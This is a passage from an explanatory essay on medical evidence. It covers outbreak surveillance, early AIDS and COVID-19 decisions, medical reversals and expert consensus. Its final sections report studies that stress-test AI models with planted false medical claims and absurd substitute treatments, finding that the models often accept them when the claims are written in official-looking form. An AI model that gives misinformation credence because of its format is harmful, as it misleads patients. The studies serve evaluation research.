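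The method can provide earlier warning. Kim and colleagues found that the Korean agency detected eight events, including a Nipah virus outbreak in India, through EIOS an average of 20 days before WHO posted them. However, WHO may have known of these events well before it posted them. The agency learned of another seven events from WHO, and it didn't consider five of WHO's postings to be events.

Reading more articles doesn't help much. *Design and implementation of an evaluation framework* (Martín-Sánchez, Esquevin and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of using EIOS at the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health agency, over two weeks in July 2023. The agency's usual list of 56 sources produced 1,138 articles and captured 15 of the 20 signals its team reported. A list of more than 1,000 sources produced 35,546 articles and captured 16, and it was faster by a median of only half a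 day. Staff would have had to read 34,408 more articles to find one more signal, which might be worthwhile if that signal were the start of a pandemic, but hardly for a routine outbreak. The number of threats both lists missed is unknown, because the researchers counted only signals the team had reported.

AI might reduce this work. EIOS version 2.0, launched in October 2025, adds AI features. Health Tech World's *WHO upgrades public health intelligence system* (2025) reports that more than 110 countries use the system. The German evaluation appeared in February 2026 but used data from 2023, so it can't show whether the new features help. *Event-Based Surveillance in mass gatherings*, a review of 28 studies, found that EIOS still needed human experts for triage, verification and risk assessment. Fitzner goes further and argues that verification will always require field investigation. For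 example, after software finds a report of a strange pneumonia, somebody still has to go to the hospital and take samples.

### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends estimated flu levels in the United States from what people typed into Google. It was faster than the official count by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), but nobody verified its estimates before they were published. In February 2013, according to *The Parable of Google Flu*, the journal *Nature* reported that the service's prediction for the share of doctor visits that were for flu-like illness was more than twice the CDC's figure.

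Google Flu Trends' estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. The system had also failed to detect the 2009 flu pandemic, which came out of season, because its developers had chosen search terms that rose and fell with past flu seasons. Some of those terms simply followed the winter.

People did have flu in early 2013, so the alarm was wrong only about the size of the outbreak. The error hardly mattered for an inexpensive response, such as reminding people to get vaccinated. But a hospital that had hired staff for twice the usual number of patients would have wasted a lot of money, which it could have avoided by waiting for the CDC's count. Google's large number of searches didn't help, because they all went through the same faulty model and shared its error. Agreement among them was therefore not confirmation, as agreement among independent reports would have been.

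### Five cases of pneumonia

The first published report of AIDS, CDC's *Pneumocystis Pneumonia -- Los Angeles* (5 June 1981), described only five patients. They were young gay men whom doctors at three hospitals had treated for a rare lung infection since the previous October. Two had died. The men didn't know each other and had no known contacts in common.

Five cases were enough because the background rate was so low. In the United States, Pneumocystis pneumonia occurred almost exclusively in people with severely weakened immune systems, and these men had no apparent reason for theirs to be weak. (One had received radiation for Hodgkin's disease three years earlier, which makes his case less surprising.) The CDC was also the country's only supplier of pentamidine, a drug for this pneumonia, and an employee who handled the orders had noticed requests for similar patients in New York.

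The CDC checked the report quickly. Its *First Report of AIDS* (2001) recounts that the Los Angeles doctors and a local CDC officer submitted the report in early May, and that editors sent it to experts in parasitic and sexually transmitted diseases before publication. The report appeared four months before the first peer-reviewed article on the subject.

The report's editors suggested that a shared exposure was damaging the men's immune systems, but they did not claim to know the cause. They discussed cytomegalovirus, a common virus that all five men carried, without reaching a conclusion. They asked doctors only to consider this pneumonia when a previously healthy gay man came in with breathlessness and pneumonia. Doing so took almost no effort and could save a patient's life, so the advice would have been good even if the five cases had turned out to be a coincidence.

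In July 1981, the CDC set up a task force, which defined the condition later named AIDS and began looking for more cases. By the end of 1982, the pattern of cases strongly suggested an infection that spread through sex and blood. In 1983, the US Public Health Service advised people to avoid sex with anyone known or suspected to have AIDS, and asked people at increased risk not to donate blood or plasma. In a 1996 note republished with the CDC's report, James Curran, who had coordinated the task force, stressed that this advice came only 21 months after the CDC's first report, before any laboratory had published findings identifying HIV as the cause.

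Curran is right that officials didn't wait for a published discovery of the virus, but it is less clear whether 21 months was fast enough. In 1982, the CDC had published reports of AIDS in people with haemophilia, who depend on donated blood products, and of a possible case from a transfusion. Asking some donors to stay away reduced the blood supply and increased stigma for gay men. But the benefit was preventing a disease that was often fatal, so the threshold for acting was probably low, and the evidence may have passed it some months before the advice appeared.

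### The first weeks of COVID-19

On 30 December 2019, ProMED published *Undiagnosed pneumonia* (2019), which included a machine translation of a Chinese news report about unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan. The post also included a second news report and mentioned 27 cases, seven of them severe. The moderator had worked on ProMED's reports of SARS, a deadly coronavirus disease that spread in 2003, and wrote that the talk on social media resembled the first rumours of that outbreak. The moderator asked whether doctors had ruled out legionnaires' disease and requested details of the patients and their contacts, but did not announce a new SARS outbreak.

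The early stages of surveillance worked well. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *COVID-19* (2021), a review that WHO's member states requested, describes how EIOS picked up the post and alerted WHO's headquarters on 31 December. Taiwan's disease control agency emailed WHO that day, and WHO's office in China noticed a bulletin from Wuhan's health commission. WHO asked China for more information on 1 January and alerted all governments on 5 January.

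Its messages about how the disease spread were less successful. In WHO's *COVID-19* (2020), a notice dated 12 January, the organisation reported no infections among health workers and "no clear evidence of human to human transmission". It also said it was reassured by the quality of China's investigation. Two days later, WHO made three statements that could leave readers with quite different impressions:

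- On Twitter, it wrote that preliminary investigations by the Chinese authorities had found "no clear evidence" of spread between people.
- At a press briefing in Geneva, Maria Van Kerkhove, who led WHO's work on emerging diseases, said it was "certainly possible that there is limited human to human transmission". UNOG's *New Coronavirus China* (2020), the United Nations' record of the briefing, contains her words.
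- Reuters quoted Van Kerkhove as also saying it was "very clear right now" that there was no sustained transmission.

The tweet could be literally true, but it had the same ambiguity as "no evidence", discussed in an earlier section. Lifehacker (2020) reads the phrase charitably, as meaning that the available evidence couldn't yet settle the question. The Reuters quotation is harder to defend, because WHO had only 41 confirmed cases and an unfinished investigation, which could not make it "very clear" that there was no sustained transmission.

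The virus belonged to the same family as those that cause SARS and MERS, which both spread between people, so someone might have started with a 50% probability that this one did too. Suppose the early investigation had a 70% chance of finding no clear evidence of spread between people if it was happening, and a 95% chance if it was not. The likelihood ratio would then be 0.74, and finding no clear evidence would have lowered the probability only to 42%. These numbers are guesses, but even much lower ones would have left the probability far above the 2% threshold for a minor precaution.

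British officials discussed the same question in private. A public health official forwarded the Reuters story and advised against further action until they understood WHO's evidence. Early on 15 January, Jonathan Van-Tam, then England's deputy chief medical officer, replied that the more important question was what officials would do differently if the report proved true, and suggested that the answer might be very little (Van Tam, 2020, *Media reports of possible person to person spread*). He was right to ask this, because a new probability matters only if it changes what people should do. But his answer seems too modest, because officials could have begun ordering protective equipment.

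WHO has a reasonable defence. Its timeline, WHO (2020), lists the briefing alongside the tweet and notes that WHO's risk assessment that day called for more investigation. Its earlier timeline adds that the technical lead had said human-to-human spread would not be surprising after SARS and MERS. More importantly, WHO had already advised health workers to take droplet and contact precautions when treating patients, so it was recommending protection against human-to-human spread before anyone had confirmed it.

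WHO also depended on China for information. Associated Press' *China significantly delayed releasing coronavirus info* (2020) found that WHO officials were frustrated by long delays even as WHO publicly praised China's openness. The praise may have helped to keep the information coming, but it also made "no clear evidence" sound like the result of a thorough search, because readers couldn't know that WHO was struggling to get the data.

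The Independent Panel acknowledges that WHO warned of possible human-to-human spread and followed its established principle of advising on the balance of existing evidence. But the panel thinks WHO could also have told countries to assume that such spread was happening. It argues that this should be the default for a new respiratory pathogen until evidence specifically indicates otherwise. That is sensible for measures that impose little burden, such as isolating patients, but it would not by itself justify closing a city, which is far more disruptive.

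On 20 January, Chinese experts confirmed human-to-human transmission and infections among health workers. Wuhan went into lockdown three days later, and WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January. But most governments did little until March, so earlier wording from WHO might not have changed much. The panel blames this partly on a failure to appreciate the threat and partly on a belief that "wait and see" would do less damage than acting. By February, the main problem was that governments had misjudged this damage, rather than the probability of spread.

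### Was the virus airborne?

The next dispute was over how the virus spread between people. Large droplets from a cough fall to the ground within a metre or two, so keeping a distance and washing hands should give good protection. Aerosols, which are much smaller particles, can float across a room, and protection against them requires ventilation and close-fitting masks called respirators. *How did we get here* describes how WHO and other agencies initially accepted airborne spread only during certain medical procedures, such as putting a tube into a patient's windpipe, and recommended respirators only for those.

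At a press conference on 11 February 2020, WHO's director-general called the virus airborne, then corrected himself and apologised for using "the military word". *Orthodoxy, illusio, and playing the scientific game* explains the remark. In WHO's work on biological weapons, experts routinely treat an unknown respiratory pathogen as airborne until firm evidence shows that it isn't. WHO did the reverse for COVID-19, and on 28 March it tweeted a "fact check" stating that "COVID-19 is NOT airborne".

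Nobody had established that droplets were the main route either. *Miasmas, mental models and preventive public health* argues that health agencies assumed it and then dismissed evidence against it. In March 2020, for example, a choir performed Bach's *St John Passion* in Amsterdam, and 102 of its 130 members soon developed symptoms, which the paper says droplets alone cannot explain. Some singers may have infected one another at close range during rehearsals, so the outbreak doesn't prove airborne spread by itself, but its scale is much easier to explain if the virus can float across a room.

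The agencies in effect demanded proof that the virus was airborne before taking precautions, even though wrongly assuming that it was not would do more harm. Nurses would treat infectious patients without adequate protection, and people would gather in stuffy rooms, believing that two metres was a safe distance. If the agencies wrongly assumed that it was airborne, people would open windows and wear better masks unnecessarily.

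WHO's best defence is that respirators were scarce. In March 2020, giving a respirator to a nurse on an ordinary ward might have left a colleague without one during a more dangerous procedure, so C was high. The shortage could justify rationing respirators, but not telling the public that the virus wasn't airborne, because a shortage doesn't affect how a virus spreads. It also didn't apply to opening a window, which cost almost nothing.

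In March 2026, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that Britain's initial infection-control guidance was flawed because it assumed the virus spread by contact. The Inquiry's first recommendation, which Patient Safety Learning reproduces, calls for "a cautious approach to transmission risk".

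## What a scientific consensus is worth and how often it is overturned

When the World Health Organization tweeted in March 2020 that COVID-19 was not airborne, many readers took this for the scientific consensus. It was one agency's position, and many specialists in aerosols disagreed with it. An assistant that means to follow the consensus first has to check that there is one, because people often use the word for something else:

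- A guideline advises doctors what to do. Its writers have to give advice even when the evidence is thin. In 2003, an American endoscopy society recommended antibiotics before certain procedures for patients with a recent artificial blood vessel. Gholami, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *Recommendation Reversals in Gastroenterology Clinical Practice Guidelines*, found that the society had cited only two animal studies. It withdrew the advice in 2008.
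- An agency's position is whatever an official body has decided to state, which may be a precaution, like the Australian warning about suicidal thoughts.
- An untested habit is a practice that spread before anyone checked it. National guidelines recommended thigh-length compression stockings to prevent blood clots after a stroke, although hardly any trials had included stroke patients. When researchers ran a large one, about 10% of patients developed clots with or without the stockings, and those who wore them had more adverse events.

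A consensus can exist despite some dissent. The philosopher Boaz Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013), imagines 100 people who each have a 95% chance of accepting a claim. All 100 will accept it less than 1% of the time, but more than 90 will nearly always accept it. For example, there is a consensus that HIV causes AIDS, even though a few scientists deny it.

### When agreement is evidence

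If 101 doctors each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and they form their opinions separately, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. This follows from Condorcet's jury theorem, an 18th-century result about voting. But if all 101 copied their answer from one textbook with a 60% chance of being right, the majority has a 60% chance too. Miller, in *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, notes that it is unclear how to judge whether the theorem's conditions hold in a real case.

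The philosopher Alvin Goldman argues that a second expert's agreement adds weight only if that expert is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false, a requirement that matches the likelihood ratio. A guru's followers would agree whether the guru was right or wrong, so even a thousand of them add no weight to the guru's own opinion. Miller thinks this is roughly right but too simple, because researchers who criticise one another's work, or divide a large problem between them, become less independent and often better informed.

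Miller's own proposal is to ask what best explains the agreement. If the best explanation is that the researchers know the answer, outsiders can rely on it. Luck, a shared bias and a common interest are the main rivals, and three conditions help to exclude them:

1. The researchers mean the same thing by their terms and share standards of evidence. Otherwise they may be agreeing only on a form of words.
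2. Several kinds of evidence appear to point the same way, and nobody is ignoring or suppressing evidence that doesn't.
3. The people who agree are socially diverse, with different employers, funders and backgrounds.

The third condition is the most disputed. Miller defends it with a thought experiment in which all researchers agree that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer. Population and chemical studies support them, and no flaw is visible. Then it emerges that tobacco companies helped fund every study. The evidence looks the same, but the funding is now a better explanation for the agreement. The philosopher Jacob Stegenga replies that rigorous methods for assessing evidence could serve the same purpose without requiring diversity. That may be true for someone who can audit every study. Most patients can't, and an assistant reading abstracts usually can't either, so knowing who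 funded the studies is still useful to them.

Researchers also need to be free to disagree. Soviet biologists risked a labour camp if they rejected Trofim Lysenko's theory of heredity, so their agreement with it was no evidence that it was true. Milder pressures can have a similar effect. In 1956, leading American geneticists issued a joint report on atomic radiation that hid major disagreements about safe doses. According to the historical work Miller cites, the geneticists worried that physicists would claim the subject if geneticists looked divided, and they doubted that the public could cope with uncertainty. They would probably have presented a united front whatever the truth was, so the likelihood ratio of their unity is close to 1.

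### Counts of medical reversals

A medical reversal occurs when a better study finds that an established practice does not work or does harm. *A decade of reversal* (Prasad, Vandross and colleagues, 2013), the best-known count, reviewed every original article that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published from 2001 to 2010. Of 1,344 articles about a medical practice, 363 tested one that doctors already used. In 146 of these (40%), the practice was no better than a lesser therapy. Another 138 (38%) reaffirmed the practice, and the remaining 79 were inconclusive.

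Other researchers have repeated the exercise with different journals and rules. Qureshi's master's thesis, *Evidence Reversal* (2017), covered randomised trials in the same journal over a longer period. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) added *JAMA* and *The Lancet*. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* covered leading cancer journals.

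| Source | Journals and years | Studies of established practices | Reversals | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prasad and colleagues | *New England Journal*, 2001–2010 | 363 | 146 | 40% |
| Qureshi | *New England Journal*, 2000–2016 | 611 | 331 | 54% |
| Herrera-Perez and colleagues | *JAMA* and *The Lancet*, 2003–2017; *New England Journal*, 2011–2017 | 1,644 | 396 | 24% |
| *The frequency of medical reversals* | Cancer journals, 2009–2018 | 495 | 64 | 13% |

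Some of the spread comes from how the studies counted reversals. Qureshi classified every trial as a reversal or a confirmation, with no inconclusive category. If we leave out the 79 articles that Prasad and colleagues classified as inconclusive, their reversal rate rises from 40% to 51%, close to Qureshi's. Herrera-Perez and colleagues were stricter in one respect, dropping 19 apparent reversals that systematic reviews contradicted. Reviews confirmed only 209 of the 396 reversals they kept. For the rest, the reviews were inconclusive or there were none.

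Ioannidis (2005), in *Contradicted and Initially Stronger Effects in Highly Cited Clinical Research*, tracked what happened to individual influential studies. Of 45 studies that claimed a treatment worked and had each been cited more than 1,000 times, later research contradicted seven, found much weaker or more limited effects for another seven, and replicated 20. The other 11 remained largely unchallenged. Five of the six non-randomised studies were contradicted or found to have overstated the effect, compared with nine of the 39 randomised trials. These results are mainly a reason to distrust striking new findings, which are usually what a dissenter has to offer, though people sometimes quote them as a reason to distrust consensus.

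### Why 40% is not the chance that a consensus is wrong

Prasad and colleagues' 40% reversal rate can't be applied to accepted medicine as a whole, mainly because researchers test established practices when they have begun to doubt them. Nobody runs a trial of whether insulin helps people with type 1 diabetes. As the first section noted, researchers tend to start a trial when the odds are about even, so the study's 146 reversals and 138 reaffirmations are about what we should expect. Editors may also prefer surprising results, a possibility that Herrera-Perez and colleagues acknowledge.

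An invented example shows how far the failure rate among tested practices can exceed the rate among all practices. Suppose medicine has 5,000 established practices. Specialists doubt 500 of them, and half of those don't work. Of the other 4,500, 2% don't work. In total, 340 of the 5,000 practices don't work, or about 7%. If researchers test 300 of the doubted practices and 60 of the others, they will find about 151 failures in 360 trials, or 42%, which is about six times the true rate.

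Studies of guideline revisions avoid part of this problem because guidelines include practices that nobody has recently tested. Internal Medicine World Report describes a study by Mark Neuman and colleagues of 619 strong recommendations in American heart guidelines. The next edition kept 495, downgraded or reversed 57 (9%), and omitted 67. Gholami and colleagues compared successive versions of 129 guidelines on digestive diseases and found 11 outright reversals. These figures probably understate how often recommendations are wrong, because they cover only the period between editions, and a useless practice can stay in a guideline for decades if nobody tests it.

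The counts are also of little help in judging suspected side effects. Nearly all of them concern whether a treatment works, and a typical reversal shows that doctors had overestimated its benefit. In Qureshi's sample, 63 of the 611 trials (10%) found that a practice thought beneficial was harmful. None of the counts measures how often experts wrongly conclude that a drug does not cause a particular harm. Reversals are also a reason to be more skeptical of unproven remedies, since doctors had adopted many of the failed practices without good trials.

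### Three consensuses that fell

#### Stomach ulcers

For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, doctors believed that excess stomach acid caused peptic ulcers. According to Miller, the belief persisted for several unrelated reasons. In 1954 a prominent researcher, Palmer, had published a paper that seemed to refute the rival theory that bacteria caused ulcers. Accepted physiology suggested that the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to live in. And drug companies had little interest in a theory that would mean replacing years of acid-reducing drugs with one course of antibiotics. These factors all happened to favor the acid theory, so people with different motives reached the same wrong conclusion.

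Palmer had examined samples from more than a thousand stomachs without finding the bacteria. That would have been strong evidence if the method could have detected them, but the stain Palmer used shows them poorly. Other doctors then treated the question as settled.

The first modern evidence against the acid theory was a series of patients. In 1984, the Australian doctors Barry Marshall and Robin Warren reported in *The Lancet* that 58 of 100 people who came for a stomach examination carried a curved bacterium, later named *Helicobacter pylori*. All 13 patients with duodenal ulcers had it. If the infection were unrelated to ulcers, the chance of this would be less than one in a thousand. But the bacteria might have settled in tissue that was already diseased. Marshall then swallowed a culture of the bacteria and developed an inflamed stomach, though not an ulcer.

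Treatment trials provided much better evidence. In a trial that Marshall and colleagues published in 1988, ulcers returned within a year in 84% of the healed patients who still carried the bacteria and 21% of those who no longer did. In 1994, an expert panel at the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for ulcer patients with the infection.

The experts were too dismissive, but for the first few years the evidence was only an early signal. People often leave this out when they tell the story as one of a genius whom the experts ignored for ten years. A fair answer in 1984 would have been that the theory was plausible and urgently needed a trial. The old view was also partly right, because acid-reducing drugs do heal ulcers, although the ulcers tend to come back if the infection remains.

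#### Peanuts in infancy

Around 2000, official advice in Britain and the United States was that children at high risk of allergy should not eat peanuts until the age of three. The experts who wrote it thought that eating peanuts too early might lead an immature immune system to react to them. This was plausible, but no trial had tested it, and the experts had little other evidence.

The British allergist Gideon Lack has recalled asking an audience of doctors in Israel, where babies commonly eat a peanut snack, how many had recently seen a child with peanut allergy. Only a few raised their hands, which was the first sign that the advice to avoid peanuts might be wrong. In 2008, Lack and colleagues published a comparison of Jewish schoolchildren in Britain and Israel, which found peanut allergy in 1.85% of those in Britain and 0.17% of those in Israel. The children's similar ancestry made a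 genetic explanation less likely, but the two countries differ in many other ways. That same year, the American Academy of Pediatrics withdrew its advice to avoid peanuts because the evidence didn't support it, but it did not yet advise parents to feed peanuts to babies.

Lack's group then ran a randomised trial called LEAP (Learning Early about Peanut Allergy), published in 2015. It enrolled 640 infants aged 4 to 11 months who had severe eczema, egg allergy or both. The researchers assigned half to eat peanut regularly until age five and half to avoid it.

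| Skin test for peanut at the start | Allergic at five, avoiding peanut | Allergic at five, eating peanut |
|---|---|---|
| Negative (530 infants) | 13.7% | 1.9% |
| Positive (98 infants) | 35.3% | 10.6% |
| All | 17.2% | 3.2% |

Eating peanut instead of avoiding it prevented about one allergy for every seven infants. The old advice had probably caused some of the allergies it was supposed to prevent. The trial excluded infants who already reacted strongly to the skin test, so it doesn't show that peanut is safe for them. By 2017, American guidelines recommended giving peanut to high-risk infants as early as four months, after an allergy test.

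#### Hormone therapy after menopause

Much more evidence supported the belief that hormones protect women's hearts. In 1991, the Nurses' Health Study, which followed 48,470 American women, found 44% less coronary heart disease among those who took hormones after menopause, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Flip-Flop Medicine*. Several other studies of this kind had similar results. Herrera-Perez and colleagues note that by the 1990s, hormone therapies were the most commonly prescribed medications.

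However, the women in these studies had chosen whether to take hormones, and those who took them tended to be healthier and better off to begin with. Because the studies shared this bias, their agreement was weaker evidence than it looked.

The first large trial to contradict them appeared in 1998. It randomly assigned 2,763 women who already had heart disease to hormones or a placebo and found no overall benefit, with more heart attacks and coronary deaths in the hormone group during the first year. Defenders of the therapy could still argue that hormones might protect healthy women. But in 2002, the Women's Health Initiative, a trial of 16,608 mostly healthy women, reported 29% more coronary heart disease among those taking oestrogen and progestin. Each year, for every 10,000 women taking the hormones, there were about seven extra cases of coronary heart disease, about eight extra breast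 cancers and about five fewer hip fractures.

Many doctors and patients then concluded that hormones were dangerous for any woman after menopause, which the trial had not shown. It tested whether hormones prevent chronic disease, and its participants were 63 on average. Most women who want hormones are about ten years younger and want relief from hot flushes. Later analyses suggested a better balance of benefit and risk for women who start before 60 or within ten years of menopause. A companion trial of oestrogen alone, in women who had had a hysterectomy, found no increase in heart disease or breast cancer. In November 2025, the FDA announced that it would remove the prominent warnings about heart disease, breast cancer and dementia from menopausal hormone products.

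When a consensus is overturned, the opposite claim still needs its own evidence. Trials still don't support taking hormones to prevent chronic disease, but an assistant that had learned only that "the experts were wrong about hormones" would have given bad advice to a 52-year-old with severe hot flushes.

### "Experts have been wrong before"

Users who reject a consensus often cite cases like these to an assistant. Their argument is that a dissenter whom experts reject may well be right, because experts have been wrong before and once rejected Marshall too.

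The first premise is true. The second is usually true, but it also applies to everyone else experts have rejected, including the inventors of perpetual-motion machines. The conclusion requires a third premise, that people who challenge a consensus often turn out to be right. Listing successes can't establish that, because the success rate also depends on the number of challengers. Five famous dissenters who were right would be 50% of ten challengers but 1% of 500.

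The failed challengers are missing from the count because few people remember them. Miller writes that "for every Galileo, there are hundreds of misguided contrarians, forgotten by history." The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism is an exception, a failed challenge that remains famous. Published case reports suffer from the same selection bias. Miller's "hundreds" is a figure of speech, and the argument depends on the number of failed challengers, which no one has properly counted.

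Any dissenter could be right, so an assistant needs evidence to tell a good challenger from the rest. It doesn't need to decide whether the challenger resembles Galileo. Suppose one challenge in a hundred succeeds. A positive trial with a likelihood ratio of 16, like the one in the first section, would raise this challenger's chance of being right from 1% to 14%, and a second, independent trial with the same result would raise it to 72%. An assistant can therefore take a consensus seriously and still abandon it after two such trials.

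The three reversals came from within mainstream medicine, so they also don't support the idea that outsiders beat experts. Marshall and Warren were hospital doctors who published in *The Lancet*, Lack was a professor of allergy, and the US government funded the Women's Health Initiative. In all three cases, researchers changed their colleagues' minds with data that others could check.

The opposite shortcut, assuming that a dissenter must be wrong because the experts disagree, would have failed in all three cases. Miller's question about the best explanation applies to dissent as much as to consensus. If a company that stands to lose money has paid for the doubts, its financial interest may explain them better than any fault in the evidence. Marshall had no such obvious motive, and drug companies stood to lose from his theory.

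### Telling a fragile consensus from a firm one

The kind of evidence behind a consensus is the best guide to how long it will last. In Neuman and colleagues' study of heart guidelines, later editions downgraded or reversed 9.2% of strong recommendations overall but only 3.8% of those supported by multiple trials, according to NEJM Journal Watch. Recommendations based on expert opinion were the most likely to be dropped or weakened, followed by those based on a single randomised trial or on non-randomised studies. The peanut advice was based on expert opinion, and the hormone advice mostly on non-randomised studies. Recommendations based on trials can still be overturned. Gholami and colleagues found that two societies had recommended the drug pentoxifylline for severe alcoholic hepatitis, one based on a single trial and the other on three, and both dropped it after larger or later trials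 showed no improvement in survival.

A consensus is also worth more if someone has seriously tried to prove it wrong. The consensus that the MMR vaccine does not cause autism is firm because the large Danish studies could have overturned it and didn't. Nobody had done anything comparable for the acid theory, which relied on a search that would have missed the bacteria. Sometimes no one has much reason to try. Studies funded only by industry produced just 9% of the reversals that Herrera-Perez and colleagues found, while studies with no industry funding produced 64%. A profitable treatment may therefore keep its reputation partly because public funders have not yet tested it.

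A third sign that a consensus is fragile is that people apply it more widely than the evidence allows. Doctors did this twice with hormone therapy. They first applied results from women who had chosen the therapy to women in general, and later applied results from women in their sixties to women in their early fifties.

The number of papers that repeat a claim is a poor guide to whether it is true. Tatsioni (2007) examined how researchers kept defending the claim that vitamin E benefits the heart after large trials had contradicted it, and did the same for claims about beta-carotene for cancer and oestrogen for Alzheimer's disease. An assistant that estimated consensus from the volume of supportive text would count those defences towards the consensus.

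Most of these signs come from famous failures, so they are subject to selection bias. Many beliefs that rest on mechanism or habit have never been overturned, and some of them are surely true. Only the guideline study compares recommendations that lasted with those that didn't. A fragile consensus therefore gives an assistant reason to state a conclusion less confidently, but not to expect the opposite to be true.

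## How present AI assistants handle weak and conflicting evidence

Research on medical AI lags behind the models that people use. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) compared the dates of papers on language models in healthcare with the release date of the newest model each one named. The average gap grew from about four months in early 2023 to about eighteen months by mid-2026. For the typical randomised trial, the gap was 21 months.

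The experiments that follow have the same weakness. Where the models are named, none is among the leading ones of late 2026, and the strongest is GPT-5.6 Sol, from earlier in the year. So the experiments are better evidence of which mistakes to look for in a current assistant than of how often it makes them.

### Trials of bowling balls and mustard gas

Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, tested whether models object to an absurd treatment when trials appear to support it. They began with MedEvidence, a set of questions that checks whether a model given the same randomised trials as a Cochrane review reaches the same conclusion. They kept 203 questions with clear answers. Then they replaced the treatment, everywhere it appeared in the question and the trial reports, with one of four things:

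- a made-up word, such as "blirbex"
- a real medical treatment, usually unsuitable for the condition
- an everyday object, such as a bowling ball or a SIM card
- a poison or illegal drug, such as mustard gas or heroin

For each of the 809 items in MedCounterFact, a model had to classify an outcome as higher, lower or no different with the treatment, or as uncertain.

The nine models included Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini, both from 2025, and several open models. Without the trial reports, they answered "uncertain" more often for the substitutes than for the real treatments. With the reports, they gave largely the same answers for both. A prompt urging scepticism made them more cautious overall but hardly helped them tell the two apart. Even with that prompt, every model answered "uncertain" more often for the substitutes by an average of less than 13 percentage points.

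The models' written reasoning contained few objections. One response rejected a trial in which cocaine was part of an HIV treatment, but another suggested that "SIM card" might mean a flat, possibly absorbable material. When the models had trial reports about poisons, up to 80% of their responses showed no sign that anything was wrong.

The substitution left the numbers, control groups and style of the reports unchanged. Since the answers hardly changed, they must have depended on those features and not on whether the treatment could plausibly work. In terms of Bayes' rule, the models left out the prior odds. Suppose there is one chance in 100,000 that mustard gas helps patients with some disease, and two independent trials report a benefit, each with the likelihood ratio of 16 from the first section. The probability that it helps is then only about 1 in 400, and it is far more likely that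 something is wrong with the reports.

Mo and colleagues point out that people usually want a model to be faithful to the documents it receives, and that it is unclear where the limit should be. They don't conclude that models should overrule their sources whenever a claim looks odd. Some of the behaviour they measured is also defensible. The questions begin with words like "Given these studies", so a model that reports what the studies found has answered literally. In 46% of the original questions the right answer was "no difference", which is also the expected result of comparing a bowling ball with a placebo. A new drug's name looks like a made-up word to a model trained before the drug existed, so a model that rejected trials of "blirbex" would also reject trials of new drugs.

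The models treated poisons much as they treated made-up words, which is hard to defend. Mo and colleagues tried two remedies on two small models. In one, a second model flagged implausible evidence. In the other, the model answered from its own knowledge before seeing the trials. Both remedies made the models slightly more uncertain, but the models still tended to follow the trials. A fraudulent paper about a real drug would give an assistant much subtler clues that something is wrong than a trial of mustard gas does.

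### Hospital notes and Reddit posts

If models rely on the form of evidence, they should accept a false claim more readily when it looks official. A study by Mahmud Omar and colleagues, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in early 2026, suggests that they do. According to Live Science's *'Rectal garlic insertion for immune support'*, the study tested 20 models with more than 3.4 million prompts, and the models accepted false medical claims about one time in three. They accepted 46% of the claims in hospital discharge notes but only 9% of those in the style of Reddit posts. Given the publication date, the models can be no newer than 2025.

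The comparison between hospital notes and social media posts is weaker than it sounds. Live Science writes that the "exact same claim" appeared in both formats, but *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, a summary of the study's design, describes two different sets of claims. For the hospital notes, physicians added one false recommendation to each real note. Some of these were mild, such as drinking cold milk for bleeding from an inflamed esophagus. The social media posts used 140 health myths already in circulation, including the one about rectal garlic. Models may have rejected more of the myths because they were less plausible, or because the training text included articles debunking them.

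The researchers also tested the models on a third set of 300 short clinical scenarios written by physicians, and the models accepted few of the false claims in it. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* quotes Eyal Klang, one of the study's senior researchers, as saying that what matters to these models is "less whether a claim is correct than how it is written". That doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because the physicians' scenarios were presumably in clinical language too, yet they misled the models less often than the notes did.

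In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) describe a cleaner experiment, though not a medical one. They gave 13 open models from 2024 and early 2025 pairs of conflicting facts about invented people, buildings and events. Both facts in a pair were equally plausible and only the named source changed, so only the source could explain a preference. The models generally preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to private individuals and social media users.

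A government agency usually deserves more trust than a stranger online because it has usually checked what it publishes, but a new side effect may have no checked source yet. The reports of menstrual changes in Sehgal and colleagues' scientific paper were originally Reddit posts. The paper added a useful count and denominator, but still nobody had examined the women. An assistant that judged evidence by its format would dismiss the posts if a woman with irregular periods pasted them into the chat, then take the same accounts seriously once a journal had published the total. It would give patients' posts the least weight in the months when they were the only evidence.

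Omar and colleagues' 9% figure doesn't distinguish a model with good judgment from one that rejects everything from Reddit. All the claims they planted or collected were false, so either model would reject most of the ones from Reddit. To tell the two apart, someone would have to present true claims in the same format.

Businesses that sell treatments can also use official-looking language, and chatbots link to them. Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots* (2026) describes a study, announced in November, in which researchers asked six chatbots whether stem cells help with autism, Alzheimer's disease and cerebral palsy. Of the 5,025 links to sources that the chatbots gave, 23.4% led to businesses selling treatments to consumers, and only 3.7% to governments and other public institutions. The share of links to businesses ranged from 53% for Meta's Llama to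 0.8% for Grok.

The researchers note that clinics selling unproven stem cell treatments borrow the language of research to look legitimate. The announcement names the chatbots but not their versions, so it is unclear how old the models were. It also counts links without reporting whether the answers were right, and a chatbot could cite a clinic's page while warning against the treatment. Still, a patient who sees a link under a confident sentence may well assume the source is independent.

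### Counting the same evidence twice

The models in Schuster and colleagues' experiment lost their preference for government sources when a social media claim appeared twice, even when both copies came from the same user. But when the researchers attributed a single copy to two different users, the models mostly still preferred the government source. They were responding to repeated text rather than to the number of people who supported the claim. That is a bad way to weigh posts on a forum, where a dozen may all retell one patient's story.

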